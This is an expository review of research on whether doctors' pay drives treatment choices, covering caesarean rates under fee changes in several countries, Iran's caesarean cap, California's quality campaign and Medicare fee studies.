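Now suppose better insurance reduces the patient's extra cost to $600. Forty fully informed patients would choose surgery. The surgeon can also lower her cutoff to $200, since the average benefit above that point is $600. Eighty patients now have surgery, and she has misdirected 40 of them. Insurance has added ten patients who want the operation at its new price and ten who would refuse it if informed.

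Xiang fitted a model of this kind to insurance claims for neck arthritis in a Chinese city, where doctors usually received about 20 percent of the revenue they generated. After a policy change widened the gap between the charges for surgery and for other treatment, surgery became nearly three times as common, with no clear change in 30-day readmissions. The effect was 1.5 times as large among patients with more generous insurance, as the model predicts.

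About 8 percent of the patients had surgery, and Xiang estimates that almost half of those who did would have declined it if they had been as well informed as their doctors. In the model, informing patients would also have the same effect on treatment as removing the doctors' financial incentive, but this follows from how Xiang set up the model and is not a separate finding.

The estimate of "almost half" also depends on assumptions that are hard to check. Xiang could not observe how much surgery would have helped each patient, and assumed that the doctor knew this exactly. If higher fees led surgeons to sincerely overrate the operation, the model would count their mistakes as deliberate misdirection. Xiang tested the model's predictions against a pay reform that let doctors in another Chinese region keep all the revenue they generated. The model predicted 18 to 23 percent more surgery, and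 the actual increase was 21 percent. This supports the model's account of how doctors respond to pay, but it is weaker evidence of how many patients would have refused an operation if they had known more.

### When a maternity ward closes

Caesarean rates also vary widely between American counties, which could reflect differences between mothers or between the people who treat them. In *Disentangling Sources of Variation in C-Section Rates*, Fischer, Kaneko and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations by studying hospitals that closed their obstetric units between 1989 and 2019. Local women then had to give birth elsewhere, sometimes in counties with very different caesarean rates.

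Suppose the caesarean rate is 25 percent in the old county and 35 percent in the new one. If the difference is due to the mothers' health and wishes, women who have to travel from the old county to the new one should still have a rate of about 25 percent. If it is due to hospitals and doctors, these women's rate should rise to 35 percent. Fischer and colleagues found that each additional percentage point in the new county's rate raised a woman's chance of a caesarean by about one point, so local practice explained nearly all of the difference.

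When the researchers adjusted the county rates for the mothers' medical risks, the effect was about 0.8 points, according to their 2026 online appendix. This was still more than expected by the 225 obstetricians and other experts they surveyed, whose median guess was that providers accounted for 60 percent of the variation. The evidence is firmer for women who moved to counties with lower rates than for those who moved to counties with higher rates, for whom the estimate was 0.6 points and too imprecise to rule out no effect.

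The closures show that where a woman gives birth can determine whether she has a caesarean, but they don't explain why caesareans are more common in some counties. Fischer and colleagues found no clear effect of giving birth in a for-profit hospital, which suggests that the owners' pursuit of profit is not the main reason. But non-profit hospitals and their obstetricians can also earn more from caesareans.

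It is also uncertain whether the extra operations hurt anyone. Fischer and colleagues detected no effect on the health of mothers or babies, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out important effects. *Geographic Variation in Cesarean Sections in the United States* reports that doctors in counties with high cesarean rates operate more often on women at every level of risk, and that mothers and babies there have fewer complications. Other differences between counties, such as the quality of their hospitals, may explain the lower complication rates.

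Kissel and Roy made a cleaner comparison, because chance largely determined which doctor treated each woman. Low-risk women whose doctor was more inclined to operate were 10 percent more likely to have an unplanned caesarean. Their health was worse as a result, and their babies were no healthier. This is good evidence that some doctors operate too readily on such women, although those doctors may well believe they are helping.

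### Doctors who sincerely disagree

The main alternative explanation to inducement is that doctors sincerely disagree about treatment. Cutler, Skinner, Stern and Wennberg (2019) classified some American doctors as "cowboys", who recommend aggressive treatment beyond what guidelines support, or "comforters", who recommend palliative care for the severely ill. *Doctor Decision-Making and Patient Outcomes* (Currie, MacLeod and Musen, 2026) reports their finding that, among elderly heart attack patients, a one-standard-deviation increase in the local share of cowboys was associated with 13 percent more spending per year and no change in survival. Wasteful care can therefore come from doctors' sincere belief in treatment as well as from financial motives.

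Doctors differ in how well they can tell who needs a treatment, as well as in how well they carry it out. In an earlier version of their review, Currie, MacLeod and Musen describe a model in which a doctor sees an imperfect sign of the patient's condition and gives the more intensive treatment if the sign is strong enough.

Applied to a slow labour, suppose the sign is a score that averages +1 among women who need a caesarean and −1 among those who do not, with a random error whose standard deviation is 1/γ. A higher γ means better diagnostic skill. If the doctor ignores her pay and considers both kinds of mistake equally harmful, she operates when the score exceeds

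½ × ln(odds that a woman does not need surgery) / γ².

A doctor who believes that one woman in four needs surgery puts the odds against a woman needing it at 3 to 1. With γ = 1, this doctor operates when the score is above 0.55, while a colleague who believes that half of the women need surgery operates when the score is above 0.

| Diagnostic skill | Women who receive a caesarean | Doctor believes 1 in 4 need it | Doctor believes 1 in 2 need it |
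|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | Of those who need it | 67% | 84% |
| γ = 1 | Of those who do not | 6% | 16% |
| γ = 2 | Of those who need it | 96% | 98% |
| γ = 2 | Of those who do not | 1% | 2% |

At the lower level of diagnostic skill, the second doctor performs more than twice as many needless operations as the first, even though she has no financial motive. She also misses fewer women who need an operation. With better diagnosis, the two doctors treat their patients almost identically, because each can rely more on what she sees in each patient and less on her general beliefs.

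Pay can affect a doctor's decisions in the same way as her beliefs. Suppose the first doctor, with γ = 1, starts to earn a fee for operating, which she values at half the harm of a mistake. Her cutoff falls from 0.55 to 0, so she makes the same decision as her colleague for every woman. The two would behave differently only if the fee changed, because the colleague ignores it.

Researchers can sometimes measure a doctor's skill separately from their readiness to treat. David Chan and colleagues (2022) studied radiologists who read chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia. Patients were assigned to them effectively at random, and those with a missed pneumonia tended to return to hospital, which revealed the mistake. The radiologists differed greatly in skill even at this routine task. Needless caesareans are harder to identify this way because no comparable sign later reveals the mistake.

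Doctors' responses to new medical evidence offer another way to study whether they believe in the care they provide. In *Selective Hearing*, Howard, David and Hockenberry examined what happened in Florida after a major trial found that a common knee operation did not help patients with osteoarthritis. Surgeons performed fewer of the operations afterwards, as one would expect if they had believed the operation worked. But the number fell less in surgery centres that doctors owned. Some owners may have found the trial less convincing because they had more to lose, while others may have accepted its result and continued to operate. Only those who accepted the result and kept operating would be inducing demand in McGuire's sense, and one cannot tell from the number of operations how many surgeons did so.

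## Do caesarean rates follow the fee?

Childbirth is a good test of how doctors respond to pay because almost every birth is either vaginal or by caesarean, and researchers usually know the fee for each. Gruber and Owings (1994), in *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery*, report that American doctors charged an average of $2,053 for a caesarean in 1989 and $1,492 for a vaginal birth.

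The $561 difference did not compensate doctors for longer hours, since a caesarean often takes less time than a long labour and the doctor can schedule it. Experts who revised the American scale of doctors' workloads in 1993 rated vaginal birth as more work, counting both time and difficulty. An obstetrician who operates therefore tends to gain both money and time, and it is hard to tell which she is responding to. Studies of fee changes largely avoid this problem, because changing the fee does not change how long the operation takes.

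### Fewer babies, more caesareans

Gruber and Owings studied a fall in obstetricians' incomes rather than a change in fees. Between 1970 and 1982 the American birth rate fell by 13.5 percent, from 1.84 to 1.59 births per 100 people, while the share of births by caesarean more than tripled from 5.5 percent. Obstetricians earned about half their income from births, so a 10 percent fall in births would cost them about 5 percent of their income. The fall would not change the gap between the fees for caesarean and vaginal births, so no substitution effect would offset the income effect.

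Caesareans could have become more common in those years for many other reasons, including the spread of electronic monitoring of the baby's heartbeat. The researchers therefore compared states to see whether caesareans increased most where births fell most. They used hospital records of more than 250,000 births and adjusted for the mother's age, any previous caesarean and the type of hospital. In their working paper, a 10 percent fall in the birth rate was associated with a rise of 0.97 percentage points in the caesarean rate. *Mind the information gap* (Ma, Norton and Lee, 2011) reports that the figure in the published version is 0.6 points.

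The response was also larger where caesareans paid better. In the working paper, a 10 percent fall in births was associated with a rise in the caesarean rate of about 1.15 percentage points among privately insured women, but 0.65 points among uninsured women, whose bills often went unpaid. A general change in medical practice would not obviously produce that difference.

Even so, obstetricians recovered very little of what they lost. A typical obstetrician delivered 168 babies a year, so a 0.6-point rise meant one more caesarean a year. At 1989 prices, this earned her about $561 more, against a loss of nearly $10,000. Doctors aiming for a target income would have performed far more caesareans. The fall in births accounts for less than one point of the 9.1-point rise in first caesareans over the period.

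The caesarean rate could have risen without any doctor performing more needless operations. In Gruber and Owings' model, an obstetrician's discomfort depends on the total amount of demand she induces. Suppose she delivers 200 babies a year and talks ten mothers, or 5 percent, into unnecessary caesareans. If births fall to 180 and she still talks ten mothers into them, the share rises to about 5.6 percent, an increase close to the change in the published study. She would still be inducing demand, but not trying to win back lost income.

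Later falls in the birth rate did not have the same result. *Is there evidence against the induced demand hypothesis?* (2002) examines the years 1989 to 1996, when American fertility fell by 10.1 percent and the caesarean rate by 13.3 percent. It attributes the fall in the caesarean rate to the growth of managed care, which removed doctors' financial reason to operate. Caesarean rates fell where managed care grew, but these plans also restrict treatment directly, so their effect may not have come through doctors' pay.

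In Taiwan, fertility fell by more than a third between 1996 and 2004, and a caesarean paid almost twice as much as a vaginal birth. Ma and colleagues expected obstetricians to perform more caesareans on women with little medical knowledge. They compared these women with female doctors, doctors' relatives and women with higher incomes, but found no such increase. Obstetricians may instead have admitted more women to hospital for drugs that delay early labour, but seem to have done so whether or not the women were well informed.

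### When the fee gap changes

Each American state sets its own Medicaid fees, so the gap between the fees for a caesarean and a vaginal birth varies by state and year. Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin (1999), in *Physician fees and procedure intensity*, used this variation from 1988 to 1992. Medicaid patients are a small part of most doctors' practices, so a change in their fees barely affects a doctor's income and the substitution effect should dominate. The results agreed with this prediction, with each extra $100 in the fee gap raising the caesarean rate by 3.9 percent, according to NBER's *Lower Medicaid Fees Lead to Fewer Cesarean Births* (1999). The researchers calculated that Medicaid's smaller fee gap explained between half and three-quarters of the difference in caesarean rates between women on Medicaid and women with private insurance.

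Grant (2009), in *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery*, repeated the analysis with the same data and found an effect only a quarter as large. An extra $1,000, in dollars at the time of the replication, raised the caesarean rate by about one percentage point. Part of the reduction in the estimate came from restoring births that the original researchers had left out by mistake. More came from allowing for trends that happened to coincide with fee changes. For example, caesareans may be becoming more common in a state because its doctors are growing more cautious, while its Medicaid programme raises the caesarean fee during the same years. Researchers who don't allow for the existing trend will then attribute the whole increase to the fee.

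In 1989 Medicaid paid doctors about $230 more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth, while the difference in doctors' general charges was $561. With the correction, Grant's estimate implies that raising the Medicaid gap to $561 would have added well under one percentage point to the caesarean rate, even after adjusting for inflation.

Alexander (2015), in *Does Physician Pay Affect Procedure Choice and Patient Health?*, obtained old fee schedules from the Medicaid offices of 36 states and Washington, D.C., for years between 1990 and 2008. The birth records did not show which mothers had Medicaid, so Alexander predicted this from their characteristics. In counties with many Medicaid patients, each extra $100 in the fee gap was associated with 4 percent more caesareans among women who were probably on Medicaid and had not had a caesarean before. This is close to the original estimate and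 well above Grant's, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

Alexander also looked at women whose treatment should not have depended on the Medicaid fee gap. The gap made no difference to women who probably had private insurance, or to women with a previous caesarean, who nearly always had another. It also made no difference in counties with a hospital that paid its doctors a salary, which suggests that money was the cause elsewhere. But only 43 percent of births in these counties took place in the hospital with salaried doctors. Doctors at the other hospitals should still have responded to the gap, so one would expect the effect in these counties to be weaker, not absent.

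When caesareans paid more, fewer babies of women on Medicaid died. The link was strongest in pregnancies with known risk factors, and absent among privately insured women and in the counties with hospitals that paid doctors a salary. Women on Medicaid were about 30 percent less likely than privately insured women to have a first caesarean, although their health was worse on average. Alexander concludes that some of them may have needed a caesarean they did not get. If so, doctors responded to the higher fee by correcting undertreatment. However, Alexander had no data on how the mothers fared, so the additional caesareans may have harmed some of them.

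Doctors' own incentives are easier to isolate in Canada, because its hospitals receive an overall budget that does not depend on how women give birth. Isabelle, Allin and colleagues (2015), in *Physician Incentives and the Rise in C-Sections*, used nearly five million hospital records from ten provinces over 17 years. They found that doubling a doctor's pay for a caesarean relative to a vaginal birth raised the chance of a caesarean by 5.6 percentage points. Obstetricians accounted for this response, while general practitioners, who depend less on births for their income, did not respond. The response was greater with patients over 34, perhaps because they find it harder to judge how risky a vaginal birth would be for them.

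Doubling relative pay would be a much larger change than removing the American gap of 1989, when a caesarean cost about 38 percent more than a vaginal birth. If equal percentage changes in relative pay have equal effects, removing that gap would lower the caesarean rate by about 2.6 percentage points. Isabelle and colleagues estimate that doctors' response to pay explains at most a ninth of Canada's caesareans above the level recommended by the World Health Organization.

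### Paying the same for both

If obstetricians operate because caesareans pay more, a payer can remove that incentive by paying the same for both kinds of birth, and several have tried this. The table also includes China, where the fee gap narrowed but did not close, and Iran, where vaginal births came to pay more than caesareans.

| Reform | Change in pay | Who received the money | Effect on caesareans | How long it lasted |
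|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Blue Cross, 1990s | Caesarean −18%, vaginal birth +3%, to make them equal | Doctors | −0.7%, not statistically significant | Average effect only |
| Taiwan, 2005 | Vaginal birth +80%, to equal a caesarean | Hospitals and clinics | Very small fall | Mostly appeared after the first year |
| Lombardy, Italy, 2005 | Vaginal birth +4% (+9% with complications), to equal a caesarean | Hospitals, with doctors on salary | −2.5% | Gone in about a year |
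| Minnesota Medicaid, 2009 | Caesarean −33%, vaginal birth +12%, to make them equal | Hospitals and doctors | About −3% | Average effect only |
| Yong'an, China, 2011 | Caesarean −33%, vaginal birth +26%, with a caesarean still paying 80% more | Hospitals | 10.1 points lower than expected from nearby counties | At least 19 months |
| England, 2013 | Caesarean lowered and vaginal birth raised, to make them equal | Hospitals | Less than −2% | Average effect only |
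| Iran, 2014 | Vaginal birth from 0.9 to 2.5 and then 1.25 times the caesarean fee, plus a cap on caesareans | Doctors | −6 points in public hospitals, −13 points among low-risk first births there | At least 20 months |

Equalizing the fees for caesarean and vaginal births had a small effect in Lombardy. *Fee Equalization and Appropriate Health Care* (Barili, Bertoli and Grembi, 2020) compared the region with neighbouring Veneto and found that the reform reduced caesareans by 2.5 percent, or about 0.7 percentage points from a starting rate of 28 percent of births. The fall came among low-risk mothers, and complications in vaginal births did not increase. But within about a year caesareans were as common as before.

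Income effects do not explain why the responses were so weak. They could have weakened the response to the reform at California Blue Cross, which cut the caesarean fee. But Lombardy and Taiwan left that fee unchanged and raised the fee for a vaginal birth, so nobody lost money, and caesareans still hardly fell.

A more likely explanation in Lombardy is that the incentive was weak. The reform added only €70 to the price of an uncomplicated vaginal birth. This price went to the hospital, which also had to pay for the operating theatre, anaesthetist and extra nursing that a caesarean requires, so the operation may already have been less profitable. The doctors were salaried, so the change could affect them only through their managers. Barili and colleagues also cite an American study by Foo and colleagues (2017), in which an extra $420 for the doctor raised the odds of a caesarean by 12 percent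 and an extra $5,805 for the hospital raised them by 31 percent, which means each extra dollar had about five times as much effect when it went to the doctor.

Raising the lower fee is also expensive. Lombardy paid the additional €70 for 278,472 uncomplicated vaginal births, about €19.5 million in total, and avoided an estimated 3,364 caesareans. That is €5,795 per caesarean avoided, because the region made about 83 additional payments for every birth it changed. Cutting the caesarean fee would avoid this expense, but it could also discourage doctors from performing operations women need.

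In Taiwan the fee for a vaginal birth rose by about 80 percent, which added roughly 17 percent to a typical obstetrician's income. *Financial Incentives and Use of Cesarean Delivery* (2012) examines a sample of 51,085 births from before and after the change. Caesareans made up 32.9 percent of births before the increase and 33.6 percent in the following year. After adjustment for the mothers' age, risk and other factors, the odds of a planned caesarean relative to a vaginal birth were almost unchanged in the first year and about 6 percent lower later. Taiwan's insurance covers almost everyone, so there was no comparison group, and a rising trend in caesareans could have hidden a larger effect.

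The payment reform in Yong'an, a county in southern China, seems to have had a much larger effect. Under fee-for-service, a caesarean brought in 5,352 yuan and a vaginal birth 1,591. In September 2011 the rural health insurance scheme introduced fixed prices of 3,600 yuan for an uncomplicated caesarean and 2,000 for an uncomplicated vaginal birth. *Cesarean delivery rates, costs and readmission of childbirth* (Meng, Zou and colleagues, 2019) compared Yong'an with two neighbouring counties that kept fee-for-service. The caesarean rate rose from 35.5 to 37.9 percent in Yong'an and from 39.0 to 51.5 percent in the other counties. The difference between the two increases, 10.1 percentage points, is the estimated effect of the reform.

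Doctors plausibly responded more strongly in Yong'an than in Lombardy, because the price gap there had been enormous and hospitals in rural China often paid doctors bonuses tied to revenue. But the estimate assumes that Yong'an would have had the same surge as its neighbours without the reform. Only one county was reformed, so something else that happened there could account for much of the difference. Complicated births also stayed on fee-for-service, which gave hospitals a reason to record more complications.

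McNamara and Serna, in *Payment Contracts for Delivery Procedures*, compared fee-for-service with capitation in Colombia, where insurers and hospitals negotiate how to pay for each service. About half of the first births they studied were caesareans. Other things being equal, a hospital that received a fee for each caesarean was 2 percentage points more likely to perform one than a hospital that received a capitation payment. In their simulation of a system where capitation covered all births, caesareans fell by 6 percent, mainly among low-risk women, and spending on births fell by 16 percent. Mothers also had fewer poor outcomes, chiefly infections. No Colombian region has tested these predictions, and the model assumes that doctors have the same interests as their hospitals.

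### Iran's cap on each doctor

In May 2014, Iran went further than equalizing fees. Its health ministry made vaginal births in public hospitals free for mothers and gave doctors a bonus of about $90 for each one. In *High Rate of C-section and Its Consequences for the Timing of Birth*, Pilvar and Yousefi (2021) calculate that doctors earned 10 percent less from a vaginal birth than from a caesarean before the change, and 2.5 times as much after it. The ministry also capped caesareans at 45 percent of a doctor's deliveries in public hospitals each year. Doctors who exceeded the cap received no fee for the extra operations and could lose points in a national ranking.

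Pilvar and Yousefi compared doctors whose caesarean rates had been above the 45 percent cap with doctors already below it, to separate the effect of the cap from that of the bonus. The bonus applied to both groups, but the cap required only the high-rate doctors to change. Among low-risk first births in public hospitals, the low-rate doctors reduced the chance of a caesarean by 5.5 percentage points after May. The high-rate doctors reduced it by 12.5 points, and within four months their average rate was below the cap. The researchers attribute most of the programme's success to the cap.

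Events in September support this view. A new national fee scale replaced the bonus and reduced a doctor's pay for a vaginal birth from 2.5 to 1.25 times her pay for a caesarean. If relative pay had been driving the decline, caesareans should have risen somewhat, but they continued to fall. Pilvar and Yousefi suggest that doctors cared more about the amount they earned than about relative pay. This is unconvincing, because the caesarean fee more than doubled in September while total pay for a vaginal birth rose by only about a tenth. The cap, which stayed in force, is a better explanation.

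Still, the comparison probably exaggerates the cap's effect. High-rate doctors had more unnecessary operations to give up, so they might also have responded more strongly to the bonus. In non-public hospitals, where the September fees applied but the cap did not, the caesarean rate fell by 8 or 9 percentage points among both groups of doctors. Either the new fees had an effect or doctors brought their new habits from the public hospitals. High-rate doctors also shifted some of their work to non-public hospitals, which reduced the share of their deliveries in public hospitals from 87 to 81 percent.

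The reasons doctors recorded for operating also changed. In 2013 they attributed caesareans to a mismatch between the baby's head and the mother's pelvis in 5.8 percent of low-risk first births in public hospitals. By 2015 the share had fallen to 1.3 percent. A standard textbook gives the true frequency as about one pregnancy in 250, or 0.4 percent. Women's anatomy cannot have changed in two years, so many of the earlier diagnoses must have been mistaken or invented.

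American Medicaid programmes may also have achieved more by combining payment reform with a firm limit. *Medicaid Payment Policies* compares state policies across 8.5 million births between 2014 and 2019. Neither bundled payment nor rules that reduced or refused payment had a statistically significant effect alone, but together they cut unnecessary caesareans by up to 36 percent.

### Time, lawsuits, requests and habit

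Since caesareans remained common after the fee gap had disappeared, doctors must have other reasons to perform them, and one is time. Before Iran's reform, 58 percent of births on Saturday, the first day of the working week, were caesareans, compared with 39 percent on Thursday, at the weekend. Many were performed in the 38th week of pregnancy, before labour could begin on its own. These patterns suggest that doctors or mothers wanted a convenient date, although any planned operation, even a necessary one, is more likely to take place on a working day.

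Corredor-Waldron, Currie and Schnell (2024) found clearer evidence that doctors consider more than the patient's condition. Among American women whose deliveries were not scheduled in advance, black mothers were 25 percent more likely than white mothers to have a caesarean, and differences in medical risk, hospital and doctor explained little of the gap. But the gap disappeared when a scheduled caesarean was taking place at the same time, which made it harder to arrange another. Because another patient's operation does not change a woman's need for surgery, some of the additional caesareans on black women must have been discretionary, though the finding does not show whether money, time or prejudice influenced the doctors.

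In a 1979 American report, the reason doctors gave most often for caesareans was fear of lawsuits. Obstetricians in the mid-1970s were ten times as likely as other doctors to face a lawsuit. A doctor who waits too long may have to explain in court why she did not operate, while one who operates unnecessarily on a healthy woman is less likely to have to defend her decision. But liability can also discourage caesareans, because a patient can sue over a botched operation that she did not need. According to Gruber and Owings, studies comparing regions with different levels of legal risk had mixed results.

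Some women ask for a caesarean because they fear labour or want to choose the date. In Iran, doctors recorded the mother's request as the reason for about 16 percent of caesareans before the reform. After the reform, caesareans on request fell from 6.7 to 0.8 percent of low-risk first births in public hospitals. Vaginal birth had become free, but an insured woman saved only about $27, which seems too little to change so many minds. More likely, doctors had been suggesting the operation before the reform or refused to perform it afterwards.

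*Women's preference for cesarean delivery and differences between Taiwanese women* reports that insurance claims in Taiwan listed the mother's request as the reason for only 2.0 to 3.5 percent of caesareans. The true share may be higher, because a woman had to pay part of the cost unless her doctor recorded a medical reason. When Taiwan raised this charge from nothing to at least $475 in 2006, requested caesareans did not become less common, so the women who asked for them evidently cared more about other things than about the price.

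Local habit probably matters more than requests. In Stanford Children's Health's *California Campaign Lowers Statewide C-Section Rate*, the obstetrician Elliott Main says that before 2016 some Californian hospitals delivered 15 percent of babies by caesarean and others 60 percent, with no medical reason for the difference. The study of closed obstetric units found that the caesarean rate among affected women came to match the rate of the place where they gave birth instead.

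Habits can also change quickly. American doctors delivered 11.6 percent of bottom-first babies by caesarean in 1970 and 80 percent in 1984. Electronic heart monitors became routine over the same period, although three of four randomised trials found that they led to more caesareans without better results for babies. About 85 percent of American women who give birth again after a caesarean have another, so a temporary change in practice can affect births for many years.

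### Did mothers and babies need the operations?

A fall in caesareans is an improvement only if the women who avoid surgery do at least as well without it. The best evidence on this comes from a California campaign that changed hospitals' habits. The California Maternal Quality Care Collaborative invited hospitals to join if they delivered more than 23.9 percent of low-risk first babies (single, full-term and head-down) by caesarean. Ninety hospitals joined in three waves between June 2016 and January 2018.

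The organisers divided the hospitals into groups of six to eight, each mentored by a doctor and a nurse. The groups met monthly for a year and a half, and the mentors visited the hospitals to teach. Staff received a 159-page manual on supporting vaginal birth and managing slow labours, and could compare their caesarean rates with those of other hospitals in near real time. The state published an honour roll of hospitals that met the target, and caesarean rates appeared on the review site Yelp. Health plans also offered some financial rewards for meeting targets, but these were only a small part of the campaign.

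Miller, Persson and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market and Health Impacts of Reducing Cesarean Section Deliveries*, compared hospitals that had joined the campaign with others that had not joined or had yet to start. The campaign reduced caesareans among low-risk first births by 2.3 percentage points, or 7.9 percent, about three times the percentage fall in Lombardy. The researchers found no significant change in serious complications for mothers, low birth weight or births before 39 weeks. They also found no harm among the low-risk first-time mothers who had seemed most likely to need a caesarean.

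Their evidence on complications is less reassuring than it seems. Birth certificates miss many complications, including any that appear only after the mother goes home. The estimate for mothers was a slight increase in complications, although it was not statistically significant. Complications had also been rising at the participating hospitals before the campaign began, which makes a small effect hard to detect.

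The benefits were clearer at the next birth. About 28 percent of the mothers had another baby within two and a half years. In the hospitals that joined first, the campaign lowered these women's chance of a caesarean at the second birth by 2.5 percentage points and their chance of a premature birth by 0.9 points. Miller and colleagues calculate that every 100 caesareans avoided at a first birth prevented at least 30 more within two and a half years. Mothers also seemed to return to work slightly sooner, but this result was weaker and may reflect trends that began before the campaign.

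In Iran, where many caesareans had been planned for convenience, reducing their number kept babies in the womb longer. After the reform, low-risk first babies were 21 grams heavier on average. If the whole gain went to the 13 percent whose method of delivery changed, these babies arrived about a week later and weighed roughly 160 grams more. Pilvar and Yousefi found no change in deaths, admissions to intensive care or doctors' scores of newborns' condition. In Yong'an, mothers were no more likely to return to hospital within 60 days, but few problems are serious enough to show up in that measure.

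Other studies found benefits from caesareans. In *The Health Impacts of Hospital Delivery Practices*, Card, Fenizia and Silver (2019) compared Californian families living closer to a hospital with a high caesarean rate to those living closer to one with a low rate. According to Miller and colleagues, babies born at the high-rate hospitals were less likely to be in poor condition at birth or to return to hospital in their first weeks, but later made more emergency visits for breathing problems. In Denmark, Norway and Sweden, caesareans became more common for babies lying bottom-first after a major trial, and those babies' health generally improved.

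These findings are compatible because they concern different patients. The Californian campaign reduced caesareans among low-risk women at hospitals with high caesarean rates. In Alexander's study, the babies who seemed to benefit from higher caesarean pay were mostly born to poor women with risky pregnancies. The same fee covers both groups, so a payer that lowers it to discourage needless caesareans also makes necessary ones less profitable, unless it can tell them apart. To do that, it usually has to rely on the diagnosis written by the doctor who receives the fee.

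## What happens to treatment when other medical fees change?

An obstetrician mostly chooses between two kinds of birth, but many other doctors can change how much care a patient receives. Studies of how these doctors respond to Medicare fees have found conflicting results. In several, doctors provided more care after Medicare cut their fees, but a later nationwide study found that they provided more care where fees rose.

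### Cuts that led to more care

Until 1976 Medicare calculated the "prevailing charges" that helped determine its fees separately for ten regions of Colorado. It then switched to a statewide calculation, which raised charges in small towns and rural areas relative to the rest of the state, as Rice and McCall explain in *Changes in Medicare Reimbursement in Colorado*. Rice (1983) studied doctors' Medicare claims from 1976 to 1978. His results suggested that doctors whose fees fell provided more intensive services, performed more surgery and ordered more laboratory tests. Johnson reports that a 10 percent fee cut led to 6.1 percent more medical services and 2.7 percent more surgery. At that rate, Medicare would save only about 4.5 percent on medical services.

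These estimates have two weaknesses. The amount patients had to pay may have changed at the same time, and Rice had too few years of data to check whether care in Denver, where fees fell, was already growing faster than elsewhere.

In the late 1980s Congress cut Medicare's fees for procedures it considered overpriced. Nguyen and Derrick (1997), in *Physician Behavioral-Response to a Medicare Price Reduction*, compared individual practices in 1989 and 1990. Practices with significant cuts recouped about 40 cents of each lost dollar by increasing volume, while the others did not change their behaviour. Johnson adds that the response was statistically significant only among the fifth of doctors with the largest cuts.

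Heart bypass surgeons recouped 70 percent of their losses after a Medicare fee cut. Winnie Yip (1998) studied 232 of them in New York and Washington State in 1987 and 1989. According to the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research's *Doctors sometimes compensate for Medicare fee cuts by increasing volume*, they performed more bypasses on both Medicare and privately insured patients, and more of the costlier operations that bypass four blood vessels instead of three. The surgeons who lost the most income increased their volume the most. An income effect can explain the extra operations on Medicare patients, whereas the now relatively higher private fees could explain only the extra operations on private patients.

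Some of the increase may reflect changes in billing rather than in surgery. Healthcare Economist's *Effect of Decreasing Medicare Reimbursement Rates on CABG Surgeries* (2010) points out that the apparent shift to more serious bypasses could be upcoding. Yip also did not measure other treatments for the same patients, so it is unclear how many of the additional operations replaced another treatment.

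Chemotherapy provides more detailed evidence. American cancer doctors usually buy the drugs, give them to patients in their own offices and bill Medicare. Before 2005, Medicare based its payments on a published wholesale price much higher than what doctors paid. From January 2005, it paid the manufacturers' average sales price plus 6 percent. On average, drugs that cost a doctor $1,000 brought in $1,220 in 2004. Under the new formula they would bring in $1,060, so her profit would fall from $220 to $60.

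In a 2010 essay for NIHCM, a health policy foundation, Mireille Jacobson and Joseph Newhouse report how chemotherapy use changed among more than 222,000 Medicare patients with newly diagnosed lung cancer. Before the new payment formula took effect, 16.5 percent received chemotherapy within a month of diagnosis. Afterwards 18.9 percent did, and almost all of the increase took place in doctors' offices. The increase coincided so closely with the new formula that a gradual change in medical opinion is unlikely to explain it.

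Doctors also changed which drugs they used. Fewer chemotherapy patients received paclitaxel or carboplatin, which had lost much of their profit margin, and slightly more received docetaxel, which was expensive. With a fixed 6 percent margin, a doctor earns $120 on a dose that costs $2,000 but only $12 on one that costs $200. Patients owed 20 percent of the price, so lower prices might have persuaded more of them to accept treatment but would hardly have encouraged a switch to an expensive drug. Jacobson and Newhouse add that doctors often did not collect this share under the old system, so many patients may have paid more after the change.

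### Increases that led to more care

Medicare adjusts its fees for local rents, wages and malpractice premiums. In 1997 it merged many of its payment regions, cutting the number from 210 to 89, and gave each merged region a single adjustment based on average costs. If a rural area with an adjustment of 0.96 merges with a neighbouring city that has an adjustment of 1.01 and four times as many patients, both receive 1.00. Fees then rise by about 4 percent in the rural area and fall by 1 percent in the city, although neither patients' health nor the cost of treating them has changed.

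Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, compared areas that gained from the mergers with areas that lost, allowing for different trends in urban and rural places. They found that a 2 percent rise in fees led to about 3 percent more care for each Medicare patient. For each 1 percent rise in fees, care increased by 0.8 percent in the first two years, 2 percent in the next two, and about 1.5 percent from 2001 to 2005.

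The last figure, the source of the "2 percent leads to 3 percent" result, is uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.3 percent to a rise of 3.2 percent. The estimate for 1999 and 2000 is more certain, with an interval from 0.5 to 3.5 percent.

A response of this size is less surprising because the doctor keeps only part of the fee. Medicare attributes 40 percent of the cost of a typical service to the doctor's own work and the rest to expenses such as staff and equipment. If a $100 fee rises to $102 and those expenses stay at $60, the doctor keeps $42 instead of $40, so a 2 percent rise in the fee raises her pay by 5 percent.

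Elective procedures such as cataract removal and joint replacement responded most to fee changes. They made up a third of all care but about two-thirds of the total response, and increased by roughly 4 percent for each 1 percent rise in fees. Clemens and Gottlieb attribute this to doctors' concern for their patients. Almost everyone with a broken hip already receives a repair, and nobody else would benefit from one. But many older people have mild cataracts, and a surgeon can operate on a few more of them without doing anything she considers unreasonable.

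Higher fees made the average service more intensive, but they did not bring more patients into care or greatly increase the number of services. Part of the rise in intensity could again be upcoding, but doctors also seem to have invested in equipment. Once a practice owns a magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner, another scan costs it very little, so most of the fee is profit. Non-radiologists provided only 13 percent of MRI scans but accounted for most of the increase in scans where fees rose, although this estimate is imprecise.

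### Can both results be right?

The studies differ in which fees changed and how long the researchers followed the doctors.

| Change in Medicare fees | Period studied after the change | What happened to care |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado regions merged, 1976 | About two years | Rose where fees fell |
| Cuts to bypass surgery, late 1980s | Up to two years | Bypasses rose |
| Cuts to "overpriced" procedures, 1990 | One year | Rose in practices with significant cuts |
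| Lower profits on cancer drugs, 2005 | Ten months | Chemotherapy rose, but use of two drugs with sharp cuts fell |
| Regions merged nationally, 1997 | Nine years | Rose where fees rose |

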